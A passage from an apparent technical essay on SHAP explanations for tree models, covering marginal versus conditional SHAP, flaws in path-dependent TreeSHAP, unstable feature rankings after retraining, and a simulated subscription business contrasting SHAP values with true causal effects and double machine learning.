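The rest of the case is causal. Janzing and colleagues distinguish between a feature of the real person and the number that goes into the model. The inputs cause the output in the simple sense that the program computes one from the other. If somebody sets the inputs in S by hand and leaves the others alone, the others keep their usual distribution. The expected output is then:

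E[output | do(inputs in S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

This is the formula for marginal SHAP, which is why the software calls it "interventional". The calculation doesn't require knowing how job loss, income and missed payments affect one another, because it intervenes on the model's inputs. Janzing and colleagues state that the output is a property of the system, not of the outside world.

Maria's marginal value of 0 for job loss therefore means that editing the job field in her file would not change her score. Losing her job may still have affected her score by causing her to miss payments, which would make missed payments a mediator. In that case, finding work could lower her score once she starts paying on time. Capturing this effect requires a causal graph, which some variants of SHAP, covered later, build into the calculation.

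Janzing and colleagues also fitted linear models in 1,000 runs on smartphone sensor data and measured how far each version of SHAP fell from α_j(x_j − E[X_j]), where α_j is the feature's weight. Marginal SHAP came closer, but this target is the marginal formula, so the test can't show which version is the better definition.

### Applicants who cannot exist

To compute Maria's marginal SHAP values, the software has to score a person with missed payments and no job loss, and the records contain no such person. With more features, it may have to score impossible combinations, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of credit history. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) argues that, for systems that choose actions, the response to a situation that cannot occur has no clear interpretation. It adds that trained models tend to use every feature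 a little, so the unused feature that makes conditional SHAP look bad is rare outside contrived examples.

The mixtures can badly distort an explanation, as a small change to the lender's model shows. Suppose the model gives a score of 5 to anyone with missed payments but no job loss, and otherwise scores as before. No applicant in the records has that combination, so every real score stays the same. But when only Maria's missed payments are known, half of the filled-in applicants now score 1 and half score 5, for an average of 3. Missed payments gets 1.5 and job loss gets −1, as if losing her job had helped her. Conditional SHAP still gives 0.25 to each because it never uses that combination.

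Defenders of marginal SHAP can reply that the model really does give a score of 5 to that combination, and that the lender should want to know this before somebody with it applies. That is a good reason to audit the model, but not to tell Maria that her job loss counted in her favour. Boosted trees are prone to this problem because a leaf fitted to a few unusual customers also sets the score of every imaginary customer who lands in it.

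Conditional SHAP also has a drawback, because it can give credit to features the model doesn't use. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on data from 25,535 Americans to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, leaving out body mass index (BMI). Conditional SHAP still gave BMI some of the credit, because it correlates with the features in the model, and those features got less. An explanation can therefore depend on which unused columns the analyst includes. Chen and colleagues see a use for this. If a lender excludes a sensitive feature but its model relies on close substitutes, conditional SHAP can reveal the link, although a simple check of correlations can too.

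One compromise is to group strongly related features. Maria's missed payments and job loss together get 0.5 under both versions, because learning both at once raises the expected score from 0.5 to 1 either way. The explanation no longer splits that 0.5 between the two features, but nothing in the lender's records supports one split over another.

Conditional SHAP has also been much harder to compute, because it needs a separate estimate of the expected score for every set of known features. Olsen and Christensen (2026) made these estimates with TabPFN, a pre-trained neural network that can predict from a new table without retraining, in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*. TabPFN was the most accurate method in most of their tests. In the rest, it was slightly less accurate than the best method but took a fraction of the time. This makes it easier to choose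 conditional SHAP on its merits, but it doesn't affect the argument over unused features.

### What TreeSHAP computes

The version an analyst gets from TreeSHAP depends on whether she supplies background data. If she does, the software computes marginal SHAP by default, as *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) explains. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) calls marginal SHAP the most common version of SHAP. If she passes only the model, the SHAP package uses path-dependent TreeSHAP, which relies on the tree's own customer counts.

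Path-dependent TreeSHAP was meant to estimate conditional SHAP, but *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) showed with a small example that it does not compute the conditional average. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) showed that it estimates neither conditional nor marginal SHAP, even with unlimited data, and that it can give different explanations for two trees that make identical predictions.

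In the example, features A and B can each be high or low. Customers with low B score 2.03 regardless of A. Customers with high B score 1 if A is low and 2 if A is high. One tree splits on B first and then on A, while the other splits on A first and then on B, but each customer gets the same score from both trees. Low A and low B usually occur together. Of all customers, 33% have both, 27% have only low A, 1% have only low B and 39% have neither.

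For a customer with low A and high B, the score is 1 and the average is 1.74. Treating A and B as simple high-or-low features, the SHAP values are:

| Method | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Path-dependent, tree that splits on B first | −0.490 | −0.250 |
| Path-dependent, tree that splits on A first | −0.287 | −0.453 |
| Marginal, either tree | −0.395 | −0.345 |
| Conditional, either tree | −0.382 | −0.358 |

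Path-dependent TreeSHAP reverses the ranking depending on which tree the algorithm grew. Take the tree that starts with B. When only A is known, the calculation gives low B a weight of 34%, its share among all customers, although its share among customers with low A is 55%. This ignores the correlation between A and B, as marginal SHAP does. When only B is known, the calculation averages over the A split, which is further down the tree, where the stored counts cover only customers with high B. It therefore respects the correlation, as conditional SHAP does. With the tree that starts with A, the two cases are reversed. *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (2021) identifies the underlying assumption that the chance of going left or right at a split depends only on the path so far.

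A slightly different sample of customers could also lead the training algorithm to produce either tree, because the squared error left after the first split is 0.160 for the tree that starts with B and 0.158 for the other. The reversal affects the 27% of customers who have low A and high B. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) gives another pair of trees with the same predictions but different path-dependent values.

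More recent work suggests that the choice of TreeSHAP method matters less for global feature rankings. In *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing*, Padi, Morampudi and colleagues (2026) trained XGBoost on two sets of records from a tutoring platform, one with 2.6 million answers and one with 241,000, to predict whether a student would answer correctly. Although several of the 13 features were strongly correlated, the global rankings from path-dependent and marginal TreeSHAP had rank correlations of 0.989 and 0.996, where 1 means identical order. The sizes of the SHAP values differed more. A student's past accuracy on the same skill had an average absolute value of 0.322 under one method and 0.280 under the other. Padi and colleagues did not test whether the two methods agreed on explanations for individual students, which is the kind of explanation where Filom and colleagues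 found the reversal.

Bénard (2025), in *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm*, partly defends TreeSHAP. The Hoeffding decomposition splits a model into the separate effects of its features and their joint effects, and the split is unique even when features are correlated. In Bénard's experiments, TreeSHAP's output, including interactions, comes close to this decomposition. But that output is noisy and sometimes mixes separate effects with joint ones, so Bénard built an algorithm that estimates the decomposition directly.

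### Who goes into the background data

Marginal SHAP has a further choice to make, because Maria's explanation depends on the people the lender compares her with. Against all applicants, missed payments gets 0.5. Against approved applicants, none of whom missed a payment, it gets 1. Against other refused applicants, all of whom did, it gets 0, because nothing in her file sets her apart from them. All three values are correct answers to different questions. (For people refused credit, legal rules also bear on the comparison, as a later section explains.)

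The size of the background data also affects the SHAP values. Maria's value for missed payments is 1 minus the share of the background group that missed payments. With 100 applicants drawn at random, that share will typically be off by about 0.05, and with 1,000 by about 0.016. Filom and colleagues note that the SHAP documentation recommended 100 to 1,000 rows and that the original experiments with this version of TreeSHAP used 200. The backgrounds were kept small to save computing time, which faster algorithms such as WOODELF make largely unnecessary.

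### Two models with the same explanation

Some critics object to SHAP itself, not only to how it fills in hidden features. Kumar and colleagues argued in 2020 that Shapley values cannot resolve the problem of having two versions. The proof that only the Shapley formula divides credit fairly takes the expected scores as given, so we can't use fairness to decide whether Maria's job loss should get 0.25 or 0. Chen and colleagues reply that the choice depends on the purpose of the explanation. This works for a lender explaining its own model, but less well for a churn report, whose readers often want to learn about both the model and the customers.

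Other objections apply even when features are independent. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, describe a tree in which the feature with the largest SHAP value is irrelevant to the prediction. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), they prove that such cases exist for any number of yes-or-no features.

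*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a tree small enough to check by hand. It appears below as Model C, with contract and complaint as its features and a quarter of the customers in each row. Model D is not from the paper and is included for comparison.

| Customer | Model C | Model D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monthly contract and complaint | 1 | 1 |
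| Monthly contract only | 1 | 0.5 |
| Complaint only | 1.5 | 1 |
| Neither | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.75 |

In Model C, the monthly contract of the customer in the top row guarantees a score of 1, regardless of her complaint. If contract is added first, it contributes 0.25 and complaint contributes nothing. If complaint is added first, it contributes 0.5 and contract then subtracts 0.25. Averaging the two orders gives SHAP values of 0 for contract and 0.25 for complaint. Model D, which ignores contract, gives her the same SHAP values.

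The two models give her the same score, average and SHAP values, but their predictions respond to different changes. Resolving her complaint would leave her score at 1 in Model C and lower it to 0.5 in Model D. Moving her to an annual contract would raise her score to 1.5 in Model C and leave it unchanged in Model D. A manager who sees only the explanation cannot tell how either change would affect the prediction, let alone the actual outcome.

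A defender can say that SHAP does what it is designed to do, dividing the gap between a customer's score and the average. In Model C, people with complaints score higher than average overall, so it is reasonable to give complaint some credit. Contract gets zero because a rise and a fall cancel out. SHAP interaction values would also distinguish the two models, since the joint effect of complaint and contract is −0.5 in Model C and 0 in Model D. An analyst can see how the score reacts to a change by changing the input and running the model again.

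These examples are constructed to produce the problem, so they don't show how often it occurs. *The Explanation Game* (2025) describes starting with a tree in which the important features are obvious, then choosing leaf scores that make those features' SHAP values zero. Létoffé and colleagues have extended the examples to continuous models, so the problem isn't limited to small yes-or-no tables, but this still doesn't show how common it is in models trained on customer data.

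*Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports a more general result, by Bilodeau and colleagues (2024), that no attribution method can meet all of a small set of reasonable requirements. Choosing a method therefore means choosing which requirements to give up. The survey also cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Its main remedy is a checklist on which analysts state how they filled in hidden features and which reference group they used. This would help a reader with Maria's two explanations, but not with Models C and D, where every item on the list could be the same.

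Létoffé and colleagues propose replacing the expected scores with a value of 1 for any set of known features that guarantees the prediction and 0 for any set that does not. The Shapley formula then divides the 1 among the features. In Model C, contract gets 1 and complaint gets 0, which matches how the model behaves for this customer. However, the resulting Shapley values no longer show how far each feature moved the prediction, or in which direction.

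Létoffé and colleagues compared the new scores with SHAP on 11 datasets. For the three with XGBoost models, they explained 50 predictions each and measured how well the two scores' top five features matched, on a scale from 0 to 1. The averages ranged from 0.05 to 0.43, and they conclude that researchers should reassess the most significant findings that rest on SHAP. Agreement this low shows that the two scores measure different things in practice, but not that SHAP is the misleading one, because Létoffé and colleagues used their own definition of relevance as the standard.

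Impossible applicants also affect the new importance scores. Across all possible inputs, only the missed-payments feature guarantees Maria's score, so it gets an importance of 1 and job loss gets 0. But checking all inputs is too slow for complex models, so the method can check a sample instead, such as the training data. In the lender's records, everyone who lost a job has a score of 1, so job loss also guarantees the score, and each feature gets an importance of 0.5.

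## Importance rankings that change when the model is retrained

So far, each explanation has described one fixed model, but companies retrain their models as new records come in. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, trained 50 XGBoost models on records of breast tumours, changing the random seed and the patients held back for testing each time. Two of the features, the perimeter and area of the cell nuclei, have a correlation of 0.98. Which of them had the higher mean absolute SHAP value was close to a coin toss, with a flip rate of 48% out of a possible 50%.

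Part of the variation came from using different patients. Of the 435 pairs of features, 162 had a flip rate above 10%. That number fell to 102 when all the models used the same training and test patients and only the seed differed.

### Two features with the same signal

Boosting can turn a tiny difference between two correlated features into a large difference in their importance. Suppose a shop wants to predict how much each customer's spending will drop. The drop is 10 euros for late parcels plus 10 euros for a complaint, and the two usually occur together.

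| Customer | Number | Actual drop | Prediction, late parcels first | Prediction, complaint first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late parcels and complaint | 45 | 20 | 20.8 | 20.8 |
| Late parcels only | 5 | 10 | 17.2 | 2.8 |
| Complaint only | 5 | 10 | 2.8 | 17.2 |
| Neither | 45 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

Customers with late parcels average a drop of 19 euros and the others average 1. Customers who complained and those who didn't have the same two averages, so the first tree could split on either feature, and a slightly different sample of customers could change which one it picks. If it splits on late parcels, the remaining errors average zero both for customers with late parcels and for those without, so a second split on that feature would gain nothing. A split on complaint would still separate errors averaging +1.8 from errors averaging −1.8, but this gap of 3.6 euros is a fifth of the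 original 18-euro gap between customers with and without late parcels.

After two trees, the mean absolute marginal SHAP value is 9 for late parcels and 1.8 for complaint. If the first tree had split on complaint, these values would be swapped. The two models make the same predictions for 90 of the 100 customers and have the same overall error. Conditional SHAP divides the credit more evenly, giving 6.1 to late parcels and 4.7 to complaint for a customer with both, but its ranking also reverses between the models.

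The example exaggerates the effect because each tree corrects its whole error at once. With a learning rate of 0.05, the first tree would shrink the gap for late parcels from 18 to 17.1 and the gap for complaint from 18 to 17.28. The second tree would split on complaint, and over many trees the two features would receive similar credit.

Real models still tend to favour one feature in a correlated group. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, simulated groups of five equally important features with a correlation of 0.9. As they added trees to a single XGBoost model, the top feature's share of its group's importance grew. The share stayed flat when they averaged separately trained models with the same total number of trees. They attribute the growth to the advantage of the feature the model splits on first, but later trees fitting noise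 could produce the same pattern, since averaging also cancels noise.

Their largest single model, with about 15,000 trees, also had the least reproducible rankings. Its average rank correlation between repeated runs was 0.938, against 0.977 for averaged models. But this model predicted worse than the others and was the least stable even when the features were uncorrelated, so competition between correlated features can't fully explain the instability.

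### Faithful, stable and complete

Caraker and colleagues prove that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking puts one feature above another whenever the model gives the first more importance. A stable ranking stays the same whenever the model is retrained. A complete ranking orders every pair of features, with no ties.

The proof assumes only that retraining can produce two models that order some pair of features oppositely, as the two models in the table do. A complete ranking has to put either late parcels or complaint higher. If it puts late parcels higher for the first model, a stable ranking also puts it higher for the second. But the second model gives complaint more importance, so the ranking isn't faithful to it. If the ranking puts complaint higher, it isn't faithful to the first model.

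The team verified 305 results, including this one, with Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. The core theorem uses no assumption beyond the premise. Other results rely on up to 16 further assumptions, and Lean can't check whether those describe XGBoost accurately.

The theorem nearly restates its premise, because one fixed ranking can't match two models that rank features differently. How much it matters in practice depends on how often nearly equal models disagree, and by how much. Disagreement is unavoidable for perfectly interchangeable features. If swapping two columns leaves the data statistically unchanged, and the training procedure is random with no preference between columns, each feature ranks above the other half the time.

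Real columns are rarely interchangeable. When one feature is more important than another on average, the share of retrained models that reverse the usual order is roughly Φ(−Δ/σ), where Δ is the average difference in importance between the two features, σ is the standard deviation of that difference across models, and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This share is about 16% when Δ equals σ and about 2% when Δ is twice σ.

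It is less clear how different two features must be for their order to stay the same when the model is retrained. The paper's two simulations of this disagree. When the features have a correlation of 0.9 and true effects that differ by 0.2, one simulation gives a flip rate of 48% and the other gives zero.

### How uneven the credit gets

To estimate the size of the imbalance, Caraker and colleagues add the assumption that a feature's importance is proportional to the number of splits on it. They also assume that the feature chosen first competes for later splits with its full signal, while the other competes only with the fraction 1 − ρ² of its variance that the first doesn't predict, where ρ is the correlation between them. The first feature then gets 1/(2 − ρ²) of the splits and the second gets (1 − ρ²)/(2 − ρ²), a ratio of 1/(1 − ρ²).

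The formula 1/(1 − ρ²) gives an imbalance of about 2 at a correlation of 0.7 and about 5 at 0.9. The measured imbalance was smaller, partly because one split uses only some of a feature's signal. For a normally distributed feature, a split in the middle captures a fraction α = 2/π, or about 0.64, of the variance, so the corrected formula is 1/(1 − αρ²). The table compares both formulas with split counts from XGBoost models that had 100 trees, a learning rate of 1 and groups of five correlated features.

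| Correlation | Original formula | Corrected formula | Measured, one split per tree | Measured, depth 3 | Measured, depth 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.19 | 1.32 | 1.26 | 1.67 |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 1.45 | 1.42 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 2.07 | 1.99 | 1.30 | 1.90 |

The correction works fairly well for trees with a single split, but at depth 3 the imbalance hardly depends on the correlation. The assumption about split counts also holds only loosely. In models of the tumour data, the standard deviation of SHAP importance per split across features was 35% of the mean for one-split trees and 66% at depth 6. Caraker and colleagues describe the formulas as order-of-magnitude predictions.

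Random forests behave differently because each tree trains on its own random sample and doesn't fit the errors of earlier trees. Interchangeable features then get about the same number of splits, and the ratio approaches 1 as the forest grows. The team derived this informally and did not test it. Two nearly equal scores can still swap ranks between forests, so the theorem applies to random forests too, but the swap reflects only a small difference in credit.

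### How common the problem is

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models with different seeds on each of 77 public datasets. They looked at pairs of features with an absolute correlation above 0.5. A dataset counted as unstable if, for at least one such pair, more than 10% of the models (at least three of the 20) disagreed with the majority about which feature mattered more. By this test, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among those with 20 or more.

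The paper's introduction presents the 68% as the share of datasets in which the most important feature changes. The survey didn't measure that, because the two features that switch places can be anywhere in the ranking. Datasets with more features also have more pairs, and so more chances for one to switch.

The team calls 68% a conservative figure because a pair that flips in exactly 10% of models has only a 32% chance of passing the test. But a pair that flips in only 5% of models still passes 7.5% of the time, so a dataset with 100 such pairs would probably count as unstable by mistake.

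The financial examples are more mixed. In the German Credit data, which covers 1,000 borrowers, the flagged pair was job type and whether the borrower had a telephone. The pair had a flip rate of 40%, and neither feature was among the four most important. In a simulated credit dataset, income and debt-to-income ratio had a correlation of 0.99 but flipped only 8% of the time, although the paper's introduction uses that pair as its example of a coin toss. In LendingClub data with 32,581 loans, no pair was unstable. Age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their order held because age was about three times as important.

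### Averaging over many models

The proposed remedy is to train many models independently, calculate each feature's mean absolute SHAP value in each one, and average the results. The company keeps its deployed model and changes only the explanation. Caraker and colleagues built a five-stage version called DASH, which varies the training settings and picks models that rely on different features. In their simulations, the simpler method of retraining with different seeds and averaging was just as stable.

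If late parcels and complaint are interchangeable, their average importances over 25 models will still differ slightly, and which one ranks higher will be as random as before. Caraker and colleagues therefore test each pair of features. They divide the average difference in importance by its standard error, which is the standard deviation across models divided by the square root of the number of models. If the result is below 1.96, they report the two features as tied.

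For pairs with a real difference, averaging about 2.71 × σ²/Δ² models brings the flip rate down to 5%. When Δ is half of σ, that is 11 models. The paper recommends at least 25, which brought flips below 1% in one simulation and to about 4% in another. For perimeter and area in the tumour data, however, Δ is only 0.15 of σ, so the formula gives 120 models, and the flip rate was still 30% with 25. The paper reports zero flips with 50, probably because only 50 models were available, so every average used the same ones.

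XGBoost by default uses every row and column for every tree, although the paper gives a different default. Without random sampling of rows or columns, the seed has no effect, and the team confirmed that 50 seeds produced 50 identical rankings. An analyst who changes only the seed could therefore train the same model 25 times and wrongly conclude that the rankings are stable. But when the team trained models on different 80% samples of the rows, 45 pairs were unstable, compared with 67 when XGBoost sampled rows itself.

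Averaging importance scores over training seeds removes little of the variation that comes from new data, so a ranking recomputed on next month's customers can still change. Caraker and colleagues measured both sources of variation in a simulation that used every combination of seven datasets and seven training seeds. For a single tuned model, the seed accounted for 41% of the variation in importance and the data for 38%, compared with 16% and 74% for the averaged scores.

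An average that gives late parcels and complaints equal credit also misdescribes a deployed model that relies on late parcels and hardly uses complaints. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that they chose equal credit as a target, and that a single model's uneven attribution is a legitimate description of that model. The average suits a report on which features tend to predict churn, but an engineer debugging the deployed model needs that model's own SHAP values.

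### One customer's explanation

The theorem and the survey concern global rankings. Caraker and colleagues argue that explanations of single customers are at least as unstable on average, because a global score averages over customers and so varies less from model to model. Global scores do vary less, but the flip rate also depends on the gap between the two features' importance, which their argument assumes is the same for one customer as in the global ranking.

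Retraining can change the global importance ranking without changing any customer's top feature. Suppose late parcels get 0.5 and complaint 0.1 for half the customers, the reverse holds for the other half, and retraining moves each value by about 0.02. Both features then have a global score of about 0.3, so either could rank first after retraining, but the gap of 0.4 for each customer is too large for retraining to reverse.

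Individual explanations can also be unstable when the global ranking is stable. The team trained 50 XGBoost models on newsgroup posts, with words as features. Only two pairs of words had a global flip rate above 10%, but the top word was unstable for 60% of the posts. In a simulation of 10,000 loan applications with five correlated income features, 43% of the 6,602 refused applicants had a different top feature depending on which of 25 models was used to explain the decision. The five overlapping measures of income make this a hard case for stable explanations, and the team has not reported a similar count for real applicants. A later section covers what this means for refusal letters.

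The explanation for one customer can also change without retraining, if SHAP uses different background rows. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, separated this effect from that of retraining by changing either the training seed or the 100 background rows, on four datasets and five types of model, including XGBoost. Retraining generally changed the explanations more on the two small datasets, and the choice of background rows changed them more on the two large ones.

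The SHAP values moved little, but when several features have similar values, a small change is enough to reorder them. On one credit dataset, with a neural network held fixed, the top feature differed in 43% of comparisons between two runs. Rankings also changed for confident predictions. Hwang and colleagues used versions of SHAP that also sample sets of features, which TreeSHAP avoids, so the figures probably overstate the problem for boosted trees. TreeSHAP with a small random background would still have some of this instability.

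Retraining dozens of models to check one explanation is slow. Zhu and colleagues instead add imaginary cases to a tree's leaves and compute an interval for each feature's SHAP value, which needs no retraining. In one example, a decision tree predicts that a patient does not have diabetes. With two imaginary cases, the size of the SHAP value lies between 0.133 and 0.141 for glucose and between 0.122 and 0.135 for body mass index. These intervals overlap, so either feature could be the main reason for the prediction. Age, at 0.053 to 0.073, is clearly third. A doctor can report glucose and body mass index as the two main factors without ranking them.

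Zhu and colleagues compared the widths of these intervals with how far SHAP values moved across 100 models retrained on resampled data. For each case, they measured how closely the two methods agreed on which features were least certain. The rank correlations were 0.80 to 0.92 for random forests, but only 0.36 to 0.57 for single trees.

The paper gives a formula for boosted trees but does not test it. The method keeps every split fixed and lets only the leaf values vary, so it doesn't account for the possibility that retraining might choose a different feature. In the lender's model from the previous section, which ignores job loss, the interval for job loss would be exactly zero, even though a retrained model could rely on it.

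## A simulated subscription business where the true causes are known

Averaging over retrained models makes a ranking more stable, but a stable ranking can still point to the wrong causes. Nobody knows the true causes of renewal for real customers, so there is nothing to check the ranking against. Dillon and colleagues therefore wrote a program that simulates customers, in which the code specifies every cause of renewal. The software company from the first section, whose subscribers renew more often if they report bugs, comes from this program.

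### How the program generates a customer

The program generates 10,000 customers and simulates whether each one renews. Analysts can see eight features: the customer's discount, the company's ad spending on her, her monthly usage, the time since the last product upgrade, the bugs she reported, her sales calls, her interactions with the company, and the health of her regional economy. They can't see how much she needs the product or how many bugs she encountered.

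Most of these influence one another. Sales calls slightly raise a customer's need, and each call also counts as an interaction. Customers with greater need use the product more and report a larger share of the bugs they run into. They also get smaller discounts, because the sales staff save the big ones for people who seem less interested. Heavier use exposes a customer to more bugs. The company spends more on ads for heavy users and for people whose product it recently upgraded. The economy is linked only to renewal.

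Ad spend and bug reports have no influence on renewal. Everything else does, and the code multiplies all the coefficients by 7, which gives this equation:

log-odds of renewal = 1.26 × need + 0.56 × usage + 0.7 × economy + 0.35 × discount + 0.035 × sales calls + 0.105 × interactions − 0.0175 × bugs faced + 0.7/(t/4 + 0.25) − 2.8 + noise

Need varies by about one unit from customer to customer, so it has a large effect. Usage and the economy run from 0 to 1, so the best economy adds 0.7 compared with the worst. The discount never exceeds 50%, so it adds at most 0.175. The time since the last upgrade, t, runs from 0 to 20, and its term falls from 2.8 at t = 0 to 0.13 at t = 20.

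True causal effects are easy to compute because the program is available. Dillon and colleagues fixed one feature at the same value for every customer, reran the program with the same random draws, and recorded how many customers renewed. They repeated this for up to 20 values of each feature. Fixing a feature also changes whatever it influences, so more sales calls lead to more interactions and greater need.

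### SHAP values next to the true effects

Dillon and colleagues trained an XGBoost model on the eight visible features and computed its SHAP values. The three most important features were discount, ad spend and bug reports. Once indirect effects are counted, those three have the smallest true effects of the eight.

| Feature | True effect on the log-odds of renewal | SHAP values | Reason for the difference |
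| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discount | up to +0.18 | fall as the discount grows | need is hidden |
| Ad spend | 0 | rise with ad spend | ad spend tracks usage and upgrades |
| Bugs reported | 0 | rise with reports | need is hidden |
| Sales calls | about +0.27 per call | rise, but too little | interactions get part of the credit |
| Economy | +0.7 from worst to best | match the true effect | |

Bug reports look helpful because the model has no data on need and uses the reports as a substitute. The code multiplies the number of bugs a customer faced by a fraction that grows with her need, then rounds. A customer who faces one bug therefore reports it if her need is above zero and doesn't if it is below. Customers above zero have about 1.6 units more need on average than customers below, which adds 2 to the log-odds, while the bug itself subtracts only 0.0175.

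The same hidden confounder affects discounts, but in the opposite direction. Customers whose need is one unit below zero get an average discount of 31%, and those one unit above zero get 19%. The larger discount raises the first group's log-odds of renewal by 0.04, but their lower need reduces them by 2.52. Nearly all the difference in renewal between people with big and small discounts comes from need, so the model learns to associate larger discounts with leaving. A manager who acted on this would cut discounts and lose a few customers.

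Ad spend is misleading for another reason. The model can see both confounders of ad spend and could have used them instead, but the code combines their information in this one column. For customers with no recent upgrade, ad spend is usage multiplied by a random number between 0.90 and 0.99, so it is nearly a copy of usage. An upgrade within the last 2 units of time adds 1, and one within the last unit adds another 1. A single split at 1 therefore separates recently upgraded customers from everyone else, and splits below 1 separate heavy users from light ones. XGBoost penalises complexity, so it tends to use ad spend rather than the two separate columns.

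The bug-report pattern would make most managers suspicious, because nobody expects bugs to please customers. The ad-spend pattern looks normal, and Dillon and colleagues point out that a company could easily discover the mistake only after raising its ad budget. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026) reports a similar error. Models predicting energy gave substantial importance to personnel, which had no causal link to energy but was correlated with size. The models did well on test data and badly on what-if questions. When XGBoost was trained according to a causal graph, personnel disappeared from the explanation.

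Sales calls are a real cause, but their effect looks too small. One more call adds 0.035 directly, 0.105 through the interaction it creates and about 0.126 through need, for a total of about 0.27. Most interactions are sales calls, so the two columns have a correlation of 0.94 and the model can credit a call to either one. Dillon and colleagues found that most of the credit went to interactions. When they trained a new model on sales calls alone, its SHAP values agreed better with the true effect. This works because nothing in the simulation influences how many calls a customer gets, as if the number were assigned at random. Real sales staff choose whom to call, so for most companies a model with a single feature would be badly confounded.

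The economy's estimated effect is right because the economy is independent of the other seven features and of need, so the model doesn't mix its effect with those of other causes. Dillon and colleagues check its independence from the other features with a chart that clusters features by how much of their information about renewal overlaps. The economy joins the others only at the last step. The data can't confirm that it is independent of hidden causes, so somebody who knows the business has to judge that. Discounts and bug reports also look fairly independent on this chart, but need confounds both.

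### Double machine learning

Ad spend has only visible confounders, so a different calculation on the same data can correct the mistake. Double machine learning, which Chernozhukov and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses prediction models such as XGBoost to remove the confounders' influence and then estimates the effect from what is left. For ad spend it has three steps:

1. Train a model to predict each customer's ad spend from the possible confounders, and subtract the prediction from her actual ad spend.
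2. Train a model to predict renewal from the same confounders, and subtract that prediction from whether she actually renewed.
3. Fit a line that predicts the leftover renewal from the leftover ad spend. Its slope is the estimated average effect.

Suppose a company spends either 10 or 8 euros on ads for each heavy user and either 4 or 2 euros for each light user, with the amount chosen at random. Heavy users renew 80% of the time and light users 40%, whatever the company spends. With equal numbers in the four groups, a line fitted to the raw data rises by 6 percentage points per euro. After subtracting the average ad spend and renewal rate for each type of user, the remaining ad spend is +1 or −1 euro and the remaining renewal averages zero in both cases, so the fitted line is flat.

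In symbols, the method assumes that Y = θD + g(X) + ε, where Y is the outcome, D is the feature of interest, X stands for the confounders and θ is the effect. The function g can have any shape, and the noise ε averages zero whatever the confounders are. Writing ℓ(X) for the average outcome given X, and r(X) for the average of D given X, the effect is:

θ = E[(Y − ℓ(X))(D − r(X))] / E[(D − r(X))²]

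Removing the confounders' influence from the outcome alone is not enough, as *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2025) explains. Machine learning models shrink the patterns they find to avoid fitting noise, so they remove only part of the confounding, and the rest biases the estimate.

Suppose a one-unit increase in a confounder raises both D and Y by one unit, D has no effect on Y, and the confounder and the random parts of D and Y all have a variance of 1. A plain comparison gives an effect of 0.5. If a model removes 90% of the confounder's influence from Y only, the estimate is still 0.05. Removing 90% from both lowers it to 0.01, because the remaining error is the product of two small errors. Ahrens and colleagues use the term Neyman orthogonality for this property, in which small mistakes in either model have almost no effect on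 the estimate.

The other precaution is cross-fitting. A model that overfits its training customers predicts their outcomes too well, and the leftovers then depend on noise that the model was fitted to. The software therefore splits the customers into several groups and makes predictions for each group with models trained on the others.

The method found no evidence that ad spend has an effect (P = 0.85) when the other seven visible features were used as controls. We know from the code that the true effect is zero, but the P value doesn't establish that. Once usage and upgrades are known, the only remaining variation in ad spend comes from a random factor between 0.90 and 0.99, which accounts for less than a thousandth of its variance. Because customers got almost exactly the ads their usage predicted, a company can learn little from them about the effect of ads.

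For discounts, the same method found a large negative effect, although the true effect is slightly positive. Step 1 should leave only the part of the discount that has nothing to do with the customer's prospects. But the visible features reveal need only roughly, so the leftover discount is still larger for customers with less need, and those customers still renew less often. Fuhr, Berens and Papies (2024), in *Estimating Causal Effects with Double Machine Learning*, tested many versions of the method on simulated data and likewise conclude that it is no automatic remedy for hidden confounders. (They also mention that it failed to reproduce the results of Facebook's advertising experiments, because Facebook doesn't record all the data it uses for targeting.)

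Even where the method applies, its results depend on the choice of prediction model. Fuhr and colleagues recommend XGBoost as the default because it did well in a broad range of settings. Lasso, a linear model that was the usual choice in published work, gave biased answers when confounders had nonlinear effects. Of the 36 published applications they could examine, 27 used only one type of model. Ahrens and colleagues reanalysed a study of how pay affects the time it takes to fill online jobs and found that reasonable choices of model led to different conclusions. They add that the theory behind the method requires more accurate predictions than tree models with default settings can guarantee.

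Half of the discount formula in the program is random. If the company had recorded that random part separately, it could compare customers with high and low draws, who have the same need on average. Customers in the higher half get 12.5 points more discount. By the renewal equation, this raises their renewal rate by less than one percentage point, which is about the standard error of the comparison with 10,000 customers. Even a clean test of this discount would therefore need far more customers.

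Economists call such a source of chance an instrument. Dillon and colleagues mention two other kinds of partial randomness. A company may introduce an offer in some regions before others, or it may give the offer only to customers above a cut-off, such as $5,000 of revenue a month. Customers just above and just below the cut-off are nearly alike.

### Which features to control for

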